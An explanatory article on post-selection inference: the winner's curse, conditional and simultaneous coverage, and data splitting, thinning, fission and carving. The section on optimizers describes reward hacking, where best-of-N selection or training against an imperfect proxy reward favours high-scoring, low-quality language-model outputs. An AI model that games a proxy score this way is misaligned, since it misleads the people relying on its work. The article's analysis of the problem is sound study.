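# Post-selection inference and its guarantees for estimates chosen as the best

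## Why the estimate of the best candidate is too high

Post-selection inference is the branch of statistics that deals with estimates and confidence intervals for quantities someone chose to report after looking at the data. In the simplest case, someone has a noisy estimate of how good each of several options is, such as medical treatments, job-training programs or machine-learning models, and reports on the option with the highest estimate. That estimate is usually too high, and the ordinary confidence interval around it contains the true value less often than its stated confidence level. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. According to *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (2026), selected winners often do worse in later experiments, or once deployed, than their first estimates suggested.

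*Post-Selection Inference*, by Kuchibhotla, Kolassa and Kuffner, quotes a 1940 passage in which the statistician Harold Hotelling objected to picking the most significant-looking of many results and treating it as the only one examined. In 1949 the economist Tjalling Koopmans admitted that "we constantly take hints from the data" about which hypotheses to test on that same data, even though everyone knows this changes how far to trust the test. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, trace the concern back to Koopmans and find the practice still common in neuroscience, genomics and ecology.

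Breiman (1992) made the best-known complaint in *The Little Bootstrap and Other Methods for Dimensionality Selection in Regression*, calling the problem "a quiet scandal in the statistical community". Breiman criticized software that searches through subsets of predictor variables, keeps one that fits well, and then prints the classical measures of fit without accounting for the search. In one example, which goes back to Colin Mallows, none of the variables has any effect, and the analyst picks the subset that minimizes a standard criterion, Mallows's Cp. On average, the criterion then puts the chosen model's error at about −0.26 per available variable, in units of the noise variance. This error is a squared distance, so it cannot be negative, and its true average is a little under 0.6.

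### The setting and the promise of an interval

Suppose there are $m$ candidates. Candidate $i$ has a true value $\theta_i$, which nobody observes, and an estimate $X_i = \theta_i + \xi_i$, where the noise $\xi_i$ averages zero. Each estimate, taken alone, is therefore right on average. The winner is the candidate with the largest estimate,

$$\hat{\imath} = \arg\max_i X_i,$$

and the task, as Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, set it up, is to draw conclusions about $\theta_{\hat{\imath}}$, the winner's true value. That is a different quantity from the best true value on the list, $\max_i \theta_i$, because the winner need not be the best candidate.

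Let the noise be normal with a standard error of 1. The ordinary 95% confidence interval for candidate $i$ runs from $X_i - 1.96$ to $X_i + 1.96$. It contains $\theta_i$ exactly when $\xi_i$ lies between −1.96 and 1.96, which happens in 95% of datasets. This guarantee applies to a candidate chosen before the data are collected, but does not extend to one whose selection depends on the noise.

### The size of the error

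That the winner's estimate is too high on average follows from almost no assumptions:

$$E[X_{\hat{\imath}}] = E[\max_i X_i] \;\ge\; \max_i \theta_i \;\ge\; E[\theta_{\hat{\imath}}].$$

The first inequality holds because the largest estimate is at least as large as the estimate of the truly best candidate, which averages $\max_i \theta_i$. The second holds because no candidate's true value exceeds the best one. On average, then, the winner's estimate is higher than even the best true value, or equal to it when the noise never affects who wins. This holds even if the noise is not normal or independent.

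How large is the overshoot? The calculation is easiest when all candidates have the same true value and independent noise. The winner is then simply the candidate with the luckiest noise, and its interval is correct only if the largest of the $m$ noise terms lies between −1.96 and 1.96. All $m$ terms fall below 1.96 with probability $0.975^m$. From that one subtracts the tiny probability that all of them fall below −1.96:

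$$P(\text{the interval covers the winner}) = 0.975^m - 0.025^m.$$

| Candidates $m$ | Coverage of the winner by the 95% interval | Mean overestimate, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 0 |
| 2 | 95% | 0.56 |
| 10 | 78% | 1.54 |
| 100 | 8% | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | about 1 in 100 billion | 3.24 |

The row for two candidates shows a bias that the coverage rate doesn't reveal. Coverage is still exactly 95%, but nearly all the misses now come from intervals that lie too high, whereas before they split evenly between too high and too low.

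The overestimate grows slowly with the number of candidates, $m$. It never exceeds $\sqrt{2 \ln m}$ standard errors, and for a million candidates it is only about 4.9. But the interval's half-width stays fixed at 1.96 standard errors, so coverage falls sharply once the typical overestimate exceeds that. Collecting more data for every candidate would shrink the overestimate in dollars or percentage points but leave the coverage column unchanged, because everything in this calculation scales with the standard error.

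The part of the noise that all the estimates share causes no winner's curse, because it moves them up or down together and so cannot affect which one comes first.

### Near-ties and clear winners

Exact ties are a harsh case. Neufeld and colleagues simulated 100 candidates with unit noise. They set the true value of 99 candidates to zero and varied the true value of the other. For each setting, they drew 2,000 datasets and recorded how often the ordinary 90% interval for the winner contained its true value.

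| True value of the remaining candidate | Coverage of the winner by the 90% interval |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9% |
| 3.5 | 78% |
| 7 | 89% |

The first row agrees, within simulation error, with the formula, which gives $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%, for 90% intervals. In the last row, the ordinary interval works almost as it should. The highest estimate among the 99 candidates with a true value of zero is typically about 2.5, so a candidate with a true value of 7 wins practically every time. Selecting the winner is then almost the same as choosing that candidate before seeing any data. With a true value of 3.5, the best candidate usually wins, but sometimes a zero-value candidate gets a higher estimate, and in those datasets the ordinary interval almost always misses the winner's true value.

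The JOBSTART trial, which ran from 1985 to 1988, tested job training and placement for high-school dropouts at 13 sites in the United States. Twelve sites showed small and statistically insignificant effects on earnings. At the thirteenth, the Center for Employment Training in San Jose, participants earned over $6,500 more than the control group in the third and fourth years. The Department of Labor then tried the San Jose program at 12 new sites, where the estimated effect was −$1,135, with a standard error of about $1,315.

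Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2023), in *Inference on Winners*, asked whether the winner's curse could explain the failure. They simulated trials with JOBSTART's standard errors, and with true effects a little over half as spread out as the estimates, to undo the extra spread that noise adds. In these simulations the winning site's estimate was too high almost 90% of the time, with a median bias of nearly $2,000, and the 95% interval covered the true effect less than 82% of the time. In principle, then, there was plenty of room for a winner's curse. In the actual data, though, San Jose was so far ahead of the other sites that correcting for selection moved its estimate by at most $3. The authors conclude that the effects at the old and new sites really did differ. (They had to impute the standard errors, because the original report gave only significance levels, but the conclusion survived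 a check on how far off those could plausibly be.)

The winner's curse depends on the gap between the leading candidates relative to the noise. With enough data the best candidate eventually stands out, but Andrews and colleagues think that describing the curse as a small-sample problem is incomplete at best. At any sample size, some gaps are small enough to behave like ties, and an analyst has to work with the dataset at hand even if a larger one would have shown which candidate is best.

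### Three meanings of coverage

To repair the interval, we have to decide what it should guarantee, and statisticians use at least three guarantees. Let $S$ be the selection rule, the function that maps the data $X$ to the choice of what to report. When we report the winner, $S(X) = \hat{\imath}$. The selection event for candidate $i$, written $\{S(X) = i\}$, is the set of datasets on which the rule chooses $i$. Let $C_i$ be the interval for candidate $i$ and $1-\alpha$ the promised level, such as 95%.

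Unconditional coverage means that the interval for the selected candidate is correct with the promised probability, averaged over everything the rule might have selected:

$$P(\theta_{S(X)} \in C_{S(X)}) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

Conditional coverage makes the same demand separately within each selection event. Among only those datasets on which the rule chose candidate $i$, the interval must be correct often enough, and this must hold for every $i$ the rule can choose:

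$$P(\theta_i \in C_i \mid S(X) = i) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

Simultaneous coverage does not mention selection. It is the probability that the intervals for all candidates are correct at once:

$$P(\theta_i \in C_i \text{ for every } i) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

Conditional coverage implies unconditional coverage. To prove it, split the probability according to which candidate the rule selects:

$$P(\theta_{S(X)} \in C_{S(X)}) = \sum_i P(\theta_i \in C_i \mid S(X)=i)\,P(S(X)=i)$$
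$$\ge (1-\alpha)\sum_i P(S(X)=i) = 1-\alpha.$$

Simultaneous coverage also implies unconditional coverage, because if every interval contains its true value, so does the one the rule picked. This holds for any rule that picks from the list, even one that nobody wrote down.

However, simultaneous coverage does not imply conditional coverage. Neufeld and colleagues show this in a simulation where one candidate has a true value of 4 and the rest have a true value of zero. They used 90% intervals widened by the Bonferroni correction, which divides the allowed 10% error equally among the candidates. These intervals contained the winner's true value in 98% of datasets overall and in essentially all datasets where the truly best candidate won, but in only 81% of those where another candidate won. Ordinary intervals contained it in 85% of datasets overall and in none of those where the wrong candidate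 won. A candidate with a true value of zero needs unusually large positive noise to beat one at 4, so its estimate is far too high whenever it wins.

Two candidates are enough to produce the effect. García Rasines gives a teaching example in *Selective Inference* in which both estimates have unit noise and the intervals have 95% simultaneous coverage. If one true value is three standard errors above the other, the worse candidate rarely wins, but when it does, its interval contains its true value only about three times in four. Researchers disagree about whether this is a problem. Neufeld and colleagues think scientists need conditional coverage, while Andrews and colleagues recommend unconditional coverage unless there is a specific reason to require a stronger guarantee.

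### When an optimizer does the selecting

In all of these examples a person picks from a list, but much selection now happens inside automatic search. An important example is the search for a good policy, which is a rule, such as a language model, that gives a probability to each possible response to an input. The policy value is the expected true reward of the responses the policy produces. The true reward is what we actually care about, such as how useful an answer is to the person who asked. It is hard to measure, so developers fit a model to a limited number of judgements and search using its score, the proxy reward. The simplest such search is best-of-N, which draws N responses from a language model and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. In the notation above, each response is a candidate, the proxy reward is $X_i$ and the true reward is $\theta_i$.

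The correspondence is close enough that machine-learning researchers have borrowed the term. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) defines reward hacking as what happens when optimizing an imperfect proxy leads to high-scoring but low-quality results, and *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the best-of-N version as a winner's curse. The experimenters in the latter work took responses to a summarization task and deliberately corrupted the proxy for the highest-scoring ones, so that within that group better summaries got lower scores. The larger N was, the more likely best-of-N was to fall for the corrupted scores. (Unlike the noise $\xi_i$, a reward model's errors need not average out to zero.)

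An optimizer, meaning a search procedure that picks whatever scores highest, differs from a statistician in five ways that affect the guarantees. The most obvious is the number of candidates. JOBSTART had 13 sites, while best-of-N can easily involve thousands of responses, and training a policy amounts to choosing among a continuum of possible weights. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports tests on models that turn images and instructions into physical actions. As N grows, selection increasingly favors candidates whose predicted scores are too optimistic, as the table of coverages above suggests.

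It may also be impossible to describe an optimizer's selection rule as an event in the data. The rule is easy to describe for best-of-N, where response $i$ wins exactly when its score is at least as high as every other score. For a policy produced by a long training run, the selection event is the set of all datasets that would have led to the same final weights, and no one knows how to write that set down. Human analysts have a version of this problem. Kuchibhotla and colleagues note that selection can be formal, informal (someone looks at a plot) or post hoc, as when an analyst changes the model because its conclusion was unexpected. Conditional coverage needs a rule fixed before the analysis. García Rasines explains that conditioning on every rule that might have been used doesn't solve this, because the observed dataset is the only thing all the possible selection events are sure to share,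 and conditioning on it leaves no information for inference.

An optimizer also reuses the same data. An analyst who is unhappy with a first result does this too, but usually only a handful of times. A training run may query the same reward model at each of many thousands of steps, and what it tries at each step depends on earlier scores. Later candidates therefore depend partly on the noise in those scores, and it is no longer clear what value to use for $m$.

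Reporting a lower confidence bound for the winner instead of its estimate does not solve the problem if the search maximizes that bound. With 100 equal candidates and unit noise again, a search that picks the highest 95% lower bound, $X_i - 1.645$, reports a bound above the true value with probability $1 - 0.95^{100}$, or 99.4%. When some estimates are noisier than others, ranking by the bound stops the search from favoring candidates merely for being noisy, but it still favors bounds that are too high by chance. Some defenses against reward hacking penalize high scores that are uncertain, so a search under such a defense maximizes something close to a lower bound.

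Finally, an optimizer can create candidates unlike anything in the data. Every JOBSTART site had its own participants and control group, so each site's estimate had a standard error. A response far from anything the human judges rated still gets a proxy score, but there may be no data for working out that score's standard error. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) contains a toy problem small enough to compute best-of-N exactly for every N up to 4,096. One proxy in it overrates two poor outputs that the original model rarely produces. As N grows, the average true reward rises from 0.31 to about 0.68 while those outputs are still too rare to turn up often, then falls towards 0.10 as the search settles on one of them. With a second proxy, whose largest error was on an output that was already common, selection lowered the true reward from the start.

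## Data splitting and its variants

Probably the oldest remedy is to choose the winner with one part of the data and estimate its value with another. Statisticians call this data splitting or sample splitting. Suppose a trial tests ten treatments on 200 patients each. The analyst randomly puts half of each treatment's patients into a selection part and the other half into an inference part. The analyst chooses the best treatment using only the selection part, then computes an ordinary estimate and confidence interval for it using only its 100 patients in the inference part. Fithian, Sun and Taylor (2014) note in *Optimal Inference After Model Selection* that geneticists do much the same when they use one group of people to find promising places in the genome and a separate group to confirm them.

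### Why independence is enough

Call the two parts $D^{\text{sel}}$ and $D^{\text{inf}}$, and let the rule $S$ choose a candidate from $D^{\text{sel}}$ alone. Suppose the selection part turns out to be some particular dataset $d$. The choice is then one fixed candidate, $i = S(d)$. Since the two parts are independent, knowing $d$ changes nothing about the distribution of the inference part, and the ordinary interval $C_i$ has its ordinary coverage:

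$$P(\theta_{S(D^{\text{sel}})} \in C_{S(D^{\text{sel}})}(D^{\text{inf}}) \mid D^{\text{sel}} = d) = P(\theta_i \in C_i(D^{\text{inf}})) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

This is true for every $d$. Averaging over the datasets that lead to selecting candidate $i$ gives conditional coverage for that candidate, and unconditional coverage follows. By the same argument, the new estimate is unbiased for whichever candidate won, so it has no winner's curse.

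The proof's only assumption about $S$ is that it made no use of the inference part. The analyst need not write the rule down or be able to repeat it. They can look at plots, drop a variable because a colleague finds it implausible, and keep no record of any of this. A machine can also do the search, and the proof does not depend on how many candidates it tries. This generality is why Kuchibhotla and colleagues recommend splitting wherever it applies. The proof does need the two parts to be independent and the ordinary interval to work for a candidate chosen in advance.

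### Cox's calculation

The statistician David Cox worked out in 1975 how much this costs in an idealized case, which Vovk (2020) restates in *A note on data splitting with e-values*. There are $m$ populations with normal data and a known standard deviation $\sigma$, and a sample of size $r$ from each. One population has a positive mean $\mu$ and the others have a mean of zero. The analyst puts a share $\varepsilon$ of every sample into the selection part, picks the population with the highest average there, and tests whether its mean is positive using only its inference part. Cox asked how often this procedure both picks the right population and gets a significant result at level $\alpha$. With $\Delta = \mu\sqrt{r}/\sigma$, which is the true mean measured in standard errors of the full sample, the probability is

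$$\Phi\!\left(\Delta\sqrt{1-\varepsilon} - k_\alpha\right)\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\Phi(v)^{m-1}\,\varphi\!\left(v-\Delta\sqrt{\varepsilon}\right)dv,$$

where $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ are the standard normal distribution function and density, and $k_\alpha$ is the cutoff of the test. The integral is the chance of picking the right population, and it rises as $\varepsilon$ grows. The factor in front is the chance that the test then succeeds, and it falls. Cox compared the result with an "exact" test that uses all the data to pick the largest average and then raises the cutoff to allow for having picked it. For ten populations and $\Delta = 4$, the probabilities of success are:

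| Level of the test | 20% of data for choosing | 40% | 60% | Exact test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| 1% | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.82 |

Cox put the efficiency of splitting at about 80%, which is surprisingly high for a method that discards so much data. But the best way to divide the data depends on the level of the test and on $\Delta$, which the analyst doesn't know in advance.

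### What splitting costs

The most visible drawback of data splitting is a wider interval. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the data is used for the choice, the interval is $1/\sqrt{1-\varepsilon}$ times as wide as it would be with all the data. Using half the data for the choice makes the interval $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, times as wide, using 75% doubles the width, and using 90% roughly triples it. This factor does not depend on the number of candidates, whereas Bonferroni intervals widen as candidates are added.

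Splitting also makes the choice itself worse, because the search has less data. Fithian and colleagues simulated regressions with 100 observations and 200 predictor variables, of which only seven had any effect. They chose variables with the lasso, a regression method that sets many coefficients to exactly zero. Using all 100 observations, the lasso selected all seven real variables in 99% of datasets. With 75 observations it did so in 68%, and with 50 in only 9%. But giving the search more data weakened the later tests. Among the datasets where the search had found all seven, a test on the remaining 50 observations detected a real effect 93% of the time, while a test on the remaining 25 did so only 47% of the time. The lasso also selected about nine variables with no effect, on average, so the regression on those last 25 observations had about 16 predictors.

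Cox objected that, because the split is random, two people who analyze the same data by "nominally the same method" can get different answers. Vovk checked how much the answers vary by simulating ten datasets in Cox's setting and splitting each one 100 times. When the signal was moderate, whether a result was significant depended strongly on the split. Vovk's remedy is to replace p-values with e-values, which are nonnegative numbers whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true, so a large one is evidence against it. An average of e-values is still an e-value, so the analyst can average over many splits without a correction, whereas an average of p-values must be doubled to remain valid.

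This solves the problem for a test of whether any population has a positive mean. It helps less with an interval for the winner, because different splits can produce different winners, and an average over them does not estimate any one candidate's value. Kuchibhotla and colleagues make a related point by comparing splitting with the bootstrap. With enough repetitions, the effect of random resampling disappears in the bootstrap, but each new split can change the quantity under study. In their Boston house price example, a search on half the data kept 10 predictors and a search on all of it kept 11.

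Finally, splitting doesn't work when each candidate has a single observation, because if the winner's only measurement is in the selection part, the inference part contains no information about it. If a candidate's estimate is an average over many patients, splitting is still possible as long as the analyst has the individual records. Dependent data are also a problem. Neighboring days in a time series resemble each other, so a random half of the days is not independent of the other half. Kuchibhotla and colleagues mention an extension to weakly dependent data but don't consider it mature enough for general use.

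### Splitting a single observation

Data thinning gets around the problem of single observations by adding noise. Let candidate $i$ have one estimate $X_i$, normal with mean $\theta_i$ and a known variance $\sigma^2$. The analyst picks a share $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1, draws artificial noise $\zeta_i$ from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\sigma^2$, and forms

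$$X_i^{\text{sel}} = \varepsilon X_i + \zeta_i, \qquad X_i^{\text{inf}} = X_i - X_i^{\text{sel}} = (1-\varepsilon)X_i - \zeta_i.$$

The two pieces share the noise in $X_i$, which pushes them in the same direction, and the artificial noise, which pushes them in opposite directions. The variance of $\zeta_i$ makes these effects cancel:

$$\operatorname{cov}(X_i^{\text{sel}}, X_i^{\text{inf}}) = \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\sigma^2 - \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\sigma^2 = 0.$$

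For jointly normal variables, zero covariance means independence, so the proof for data splitting applies unchanged. The analyst picks the candidate with the largest $X_i^{\text{sel}}$ and reports $X_i^{\text{inf}}/(1-\varepsilon)$, plus or minus $1.96\,\sigma/\sqrt{1-\varepsilon}$. Suppose the winner's original estimate is 3, $\sigma = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.5$, and the artificial noise is 0.4. The selection piece is then 1.9 and the inference piece 1.1, so the new estimate is 2.2, with a 95% interval from about −0.6 to 5.0. With 100 equally good candidates, this interval has exactly 95% coverage, while the ordinary interval has 8%.

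The two pieces are independent only if the variance used to split the data is correct. *Data thinning for convolution-closed distributions* (Neufeld, Dharamshi and colleagues, 2023) shows that if the analyst assumes a variance $\tilde\sigma^2$ instead of the true $\sigma^2$, the covariance of the pieces is $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)(\sigma^2 - \tilde\sigma^2)$. Assuming too small a variance therefore leaves the pieces positively correlated, and some of the winner's curse remains. With 100 equal candidates, an even split and an assumed variance half the true one, the winner's new estimate is still about one standard error too high on average, compared with 2.5 for the original estimate.

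The same paper extends thinning to other distributions, including the binomial, gamma and negative binomial, usually if the analyst knows a second parameter. Thinning Poisson counts does not require this knowledge. The analyst assigns each counted event to the selection piece with probability $\varepsilon$, and the two resulting counts are independent. *Generalized Data Thinning Using Sufficient Statistics* (2023) gives a construction that includes both thinning and ordinary data splitting as special cases.

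Thinning is impossible for a single yes-or-no outcome. Data fission, which Leiner, Duan and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Data fission*, covers this case by giving up independence. For normal data, fission uses $X + \tau Z$ for the choice and $X - Z/\tau$ for the estimate, where $Z$ is artificial noise with the same variance as $X$. These pieces are independent, and apart from a change of scale this is thinning with $\varepsilon = 1/(1+\tau^2)$. For a yes-or-no outcome $X$ that is 1 with probability $\theta$, the analyst flips the recorded value with some probability $p$ and gives the search only the possibly flipped copy, $f$. The inference then uses the original outcome, whose distribution given the copy is known:

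$$P(X = 1 \mid f) = \frac{\theta}{\theta + (1-\theta)\left[p/(1-p)\right]^{2f-1}}.$$

If $\theta$ is 0.5 and $p$ is 0.2, an outcome whose copy shows 1 has an 80% chance of being 1. An analyst who ignored this conditioning and treated the originals as fresh data would again be misled by the search. The search can still take any form, because the calculation conditions on everything the search had access to. But standard software doesn't fit these conditional distributions, and Neufeld and colleagues warn in their 2026 review that the distributions can depend on the parameter of interest in such a complicated way that inference becomes extremely hard.

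These assumptions are hard to meet with real data. *Practical limitations for real-life application of data fission and data thinning* (2024) stresses that normal and negative binomial data both require a scale parameter. When the analyst is searching for clusters, the variance required is the variance within each true group, and the true groups are not known beforehand. Neufeld and colleagues took 1,000 blood cells of a single type, had an algorithm sort them into two clusters, and tested 1,000 genes for differences between the clusters, where there should have been almost none. Ordinary tests that ignored the clustering did worst. Thinning helped, but its p-values were still too small, probably because the counts did not follow the assumed distributions. Fission, which split the counts exactly as Poisson thinning did but allowed for dependence between the pieces, did slightly better. This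 fits the view of Neufeld, Dharamshi and colleagues (2024), in *Discussion of "Data fission"*, that fission is a remedy for thinning with the wrong distribution.

### Using what the search left over

Data splitting does not use the selection part to compute the interval, although the choice usually depends on only a little of the information in it. Fithian and colleagues proposed data carving to recover the rest. The search still uses only the selection part, but the interval uses all the data, with probabilities calculated conditional on the selection event $\{S(D^{\text{sel}}) = i\}$.

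Their simplest example has two independent observations, $Y_1$ and $Y_2$, both normal with mean $\mu$ and variance 1. The analyst estimates $\mu$ only if $Y_1$ exceeds 3. Splitting gives the interval $Y_2 \pm 1.96$, while carving uses the distribution of $Y_1 + Y_2$ given that $Y_1 > 3$. If $\mu$ is far above 3, $Y_1$ almost always exceeds 3, so it is nearly as good as a fresh observation, and the splitting interval is about 41% longer than it needs to be. If $\mu$ is far below 3, a $Y_1$ that passes the cutoff lies just above 3 whatever the exact value of $\mu$, so it carries almost no information about $\mu$ and carving gains almost nothing.

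Fithian and colleagues prove that tests based on splitting are inadmissible under general conditions, meaning that another test with the same error guarantee is at least as likely to detect every real effect and more likely to detect some. In their simulation, when the lasso used 75 of the 100 observations to make the choice, the detection rate was 47% with splitting and 97% with carving. When the lasso used all 100 observations and the test conditioned on the result, the rate was 80%. Holding back two observations raised it to 91%, and they could not explain why so few made such a difference.

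Randomized selection searches a noisy copy of the data, as thinning does, but then computes the interval from all the original data, conditional on the choice, as carving does. For example, the search might choose the candidate with the largest $X_i + W_i$, where $W_i$ is artificial noise. Some papers don't separate randomized selection from carving. *Splitting strategies for post-selection inference* (García Rasines and Young, 2021) uses "carving" for both, and *Flexible Selective Inference with Flow-based Transport Maps* (2025) likewise describes carving with a choice that depends on the data and a separate random variable.

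Both methods require the analyst to know the selection rule and work out the distribution of the data given its outcome, so neither allows the informal searches that splitting does. Leiner and colleagues note that plotting the data or removing a few outliers by eye is enough to make carving intractable.

### How each method divides the information

The review by Neufeld and colleagues compares these methods through Fisher information, which measures how precisely data can pin down an unknown value. For $n$ independent normal observations with variance $\sigma^2$, the information about their mean is $n/\sigma^2$, and the standard error is one over its square root. The information in a dataset that the analyst has split or thinned adds up as follows:

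$$\mathcal I_{\text{total}} = \mathcal I_{\text{choice}} + E\left[\mathcal I_{\text{selection part, given the choice}}\right] + \mathcal I_{\text{inference part}}.$$

The first term is the information about the unknown values in the winner's identity alone. No method with conditional coverage can use it. The middle term is the remaining information in the selection part. Splitting and thinning discard it, and fission loses similar information, while carving and randomized selection use it for the interval.

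| Method | The search uses | The interval uses | Can the search be informal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data splitting | some of the observations | the other observations | yes |
| Data thinning | a noisy piece of every observation | the independent remainder | yes |
| Data fission | a noisy piece of every observation | a second piece, given the first | yes |
| Data carving | some of the observations | all observations, given the choice | no |
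| Randomized selection | a noisy copy of the data | all observations, given the choice | no |

The middle term is large when one candidate is far ahead, because learning that it won reveals almost nothing new. Carving and randomized selection then keep nearly all the information, whereas splitting keeps a share $1-\varepsilon$ whether the choice was easy or hard.

When the observations are not identically distributed, splitting leaves that share of the information only on average. A random half of the patients may include few people over 70, which makes an interval for that age group wide. Thinning avoids this by leaving exactly $1-\varepsilon$ of the information about every candidate, so its intervals can be shorter than those from splitting with the same $\varepsilon$.

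### A simulation with regression trees

Neufeld and colleagues compared the methods on regression trees, which divide observations into groups using conditions such as whether a patient is over 45. Each simulated dataset had 200 observations and 20 explanatory variables, three of which determined which of four true groups an observation belonged to. The group means were 0, $\beta$, $\beta$ and $2\beta$, and the noise had a standard deviation of 2.5. They set $\beta$ to 1, 2 and 5 and generated 1,000 datasets for each value. They fitted a tree with four groups to each dataset and computed a 90% interval for the mean of every group in the tree. For splitting and thinning, they used 50%, 75% or 90% of the information to fit the tree. For randomized selection, they added noise with 0.25, 1 or 4 times the variance of the noise in the data. They also included full conditional inference, which uses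 all the data both to make the choice and to compute the interval, conditional on that choice.

Every method except the ordinary interval reached 90% coverage at all three signal strengths, and the ordinary interval reached it at $\beta = 5$. The methods differed in how well the tree recovered the true groups and in how long the intervals were.

Full conditional inference recovered the groups best because it used all the data to search for them, but its intervals were often extremely wide and sometimes infinite, especially when the signal was weak. Splitting and thinning recovered the groups about equally well. Splitting sometimes left a group with no observations in the inference part, and the interval then ran from minus infinity to infinity. The smallest true group contains about 8% of the observations, so if the analyst holds back only 20 of the 200 for inference, the chance that none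 of them falls in that group is roughly one in five. Thinning always gave finite intervals. As the signal grew, full conditional intervals became shorter, and their median length fell below that of splitting and thinning, whose intervals did not shorten.

Randomized selection performed best. For the same quality of choice, its intervals were shorter than those from splitting or thinning, shrank further as the signal grew, and never became extremely long. The comparison did favor randomized selection, thinning and full conditional inference over splitting in one respect. Those three methods require the noise variance, and the experimenters supplied the true value, which splitting does not need.

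### Splitting against an optimizer

The proof places no limit on the search, so it applies whether a person or an optimizer does the searching. Suppose a developer searches through millions of policies using a proxy reward, picks one, and only then has people judge 1,000 of its responses to fresh prompts as acceptable or not. The 95% interval for the share of acceptable responses extends at most about 3.1 percentage points either way. It would be no wider if the search had covered a billion policies, or if nobody understood how the search worked.

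Thinning and fission share this property, provided the optimizer never has access to the original data. With both $X_i$ and $X_i^{\text{sel}}$, it could recover the inference piece by subtraction. Carving and randomized selection are more efficient and can work for best-of-N, but not for a long training run, because nobody can write down its selection event. Data splitting is less efficient but doesn't require describing the selection event, an advantage that matters more as searches become more complicated.

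The guarantee depends on using the inference part only once. Suppose no candidate is any better than the policy already in use, and the developer will switch only if the 95% lower confidence bound on the improvement is above zero. The search proposes candidate A, and the held-out data wrongly approve it with probability 5%, as promised. If A fails, the developer searches again and tests candidate B on the same held-out data. When the errors for A and B are independent, the chance of a wrong approval is now

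$$0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.05 = 9.75\%.$$

After ten such rounds it is 40%. The formula in the proof no longer applies, because fixing the selection part doesn't fix the reported candidate, which now also depends on the held-out result for A.

Reusing held-out data does much more harm if the second round of search learns more than pass or fail. Suppose a policy answers 100 held-out yes-or-no questions by guessing, and a developer looks once at which answers were wrong. Another round of search finds a policy that differs only on those questions. It scores 100 out of 100, with a standard 95% interval from about 96% to 100%, but it is still right only half the time on new questions. According to *Dataset splitting*, a University of Cambridge teaching note, the usual problem with testing the best of several results doesn't arise if researchers use the test set only once. Redrawing the random split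 until the result looks good also breaks that condition. Human analysts have good reasons to return to the data after seeing the held-out results, too. Kuchibhotla and colleagues point out that a model chosen on one half of the data may give estimates on the other half that contradict what scientists know about the subject, and that there is no easy way to apply splitting that rules this out.

Looking at the result for A does no harm if the developer reports it whatever it turns out to be. A developer who may want to go back and choose again can set aside a new inference part for each round, which leaves less data for each, or use methods designed for reusing the same held-out data.

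Held-out data can also influence a search before it begins. In the blood-cell study, Neufeld and colleagues selected the 1,000 genes using the full dataset, including the part they later used for testing, so that they could compare all the methods on the same genes. They acknowledge that this reuses the data slightly. A developer does something similar by evaluating a policy on human judgements that also went into training the reward model, or on prompts nearly identical to those in the search.

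Even an inference part that played no role in the selection supports conclusions only about the conditions it came from. If the JOBSTART researchers had split the San Jose participants in two and confirmed the program's success on the second half, they would have had a sound estimate for San Jose but no warning that the program would later fail at 12 new sites. For a policy, the held-out measurements must be of the true reward, on the kind of prompts the policy will receive in use. If the same reward model scores the held-out responses, the interval will be valid for the average proxy reward, and the reward model's consistent errors will be in both parts of the data.

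## Simultaneous intervals for every candidate

Data splitting protects the interval by keeping part of the data out of the search. Simultaneous inference uses all the data in the search, but widens every candidate's interval so that, with probability $1-\alpha$, all the intervals are correct at once. The winner's interval is then correct too, whatever rule picked it.

### From Bonferroni to the largest error

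The simplest version is the Bonferroni interval. With $m$ candidates, and a standard error of $\sigma_i$ for candidate $i$, it is

$$X_i \pm z_{1-\alpha/(2m)}\,\sigma_i,$$

where $z_q$ is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability $q$. Each interval misses with probability $\alpha/m$. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so the chance of any miss is at most $m \times \alpha/m = \alpha$. This holds however the estimates are correlated.

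When estimates are strongly correlated, though, their intervals tend to miss together, and Bonferroni intervals are wider than necessary. The intervals $X_i \pm K\sigma_i$ are all correct exactly when the largest standardized error, $\max_i |\xi_i|/\sigma_i$, is at most $K$, so the analyst can get narrower intervals by setting $K$ to the value that this maximum stays below with probability $1-\alpha$. If the noise is normal with known correlations, a computer can find $K$ for 95% intervals by drawing many sets of $m$ noise terms, recording the largest standardized error in each set, and taking the 95th percentile. For independent candidates, $K$ solves $(2\Phi(K)-1)^m = 1-\alpha$. The table gives half-widths at 95%, in standard errors of the full sample.

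| Candidates $m$ | Bonferroni | Largest error, independent candidates | Half split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96 | 1.96 | 2.77 |
| 2 | 2.24 | 2.24 | 2.77 |
| 10 | 2.81 | 2.80 | 2.77 |
| 100 | 3.48 | 3.47 | 2.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.06 | 4.05 | 2.77 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.45 | 5.45 | 2.77 |

Intervals based on the largest error are almost no narrower than Bonferroni intervals when the candidates are independent, but they are narrower when candidates resemble each other. If a list of 100 policies is really ten policies entered ten times each, the Bonferroni critical value is still 3.48, while the largest-error value is 2.80.

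The multiplier grows slowly, at about the same rate as the winner's overestimate. Going from 100 candidates to a million makes the intervals only 57% wider. However, the 5.45 in the last row comes from a tail probability of 1 in 40 million, and an estimate that is close to normal for most purposes may be far from normal at that extreme.

### Is a half split better?

An interval computed from half the data has a half-width of $1.96 \times \sqrt{2} = 2.77$ full-sample standard errors, regardless of the number of candidates. Bonferroni intervals are wider than this when there are nine or more candidates, and largest-error intervals are wider when there are ten or more independent candidates. With a million candidates, simultaneous intervals are about twice as wide as intervals from half the data.

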